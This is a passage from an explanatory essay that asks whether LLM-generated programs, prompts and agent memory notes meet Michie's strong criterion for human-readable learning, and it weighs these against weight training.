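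The 49.1 per cent figure measures how well programs fit answers the language model had already seen, not how well they predict a person's next answer, so it is not accuracy in Michie's sense. Several programs can also fit the same answer. When LeGris and colleagues tested the method on 148 errors they had generated with known programs, it found a matching program for 99.3 per cent of them but recovered the exact original in only about two-thirds of cases. A short program that reproduces someone's mistake may therefore not be the rule the person followed.

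### Are these strong learners?

Michie's strong criterion concerns what a learner can express, regardless of how the learner found it. An engineer can check the scheduling formula without knowing why the language model proposed it. Evolved code that an ordinary computer runs can therefore meet the criterion if its parts have clear meanings and it performs better on new data. But the language model's ability to propose good edits comes from earlier training and remains in its weights, whereas in inductive logic programming people can read the search procedure as well as the result.

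Prompts and notes have a weaker claim than code to meeting Michie's requirement, because an opaque model also has to carry them out. A line of Python has a fixed meaning, but the effect of a sentence depends on the model that reads it, as the prompt about honey and dolphins showed. People can read a change to a prompt, but they still have to test how it affects the model's behaviour.

The number of notes can also become a problem. Tablan and colleagues' agent writes one rule after each conversation, so a single experiment could produce 388 rules. Their software merges and removes rules without human review. A bank with thousands of conversations a day could soon have more rules than its staff could read, even if each one was clear.

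Weight training works better when people cannot put the missing skill into words or code, as with Stockfish's evaluation of chess positions and perhaps competition mathematics, where GEPA fell behind. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that an agent with frozen weights is no more competent than before without the relevant note. It recommends fine-tuning the model on condensed records of the agent's experience. Engineers could still read the records, but they would have to test the model to find out what it had learned from them.
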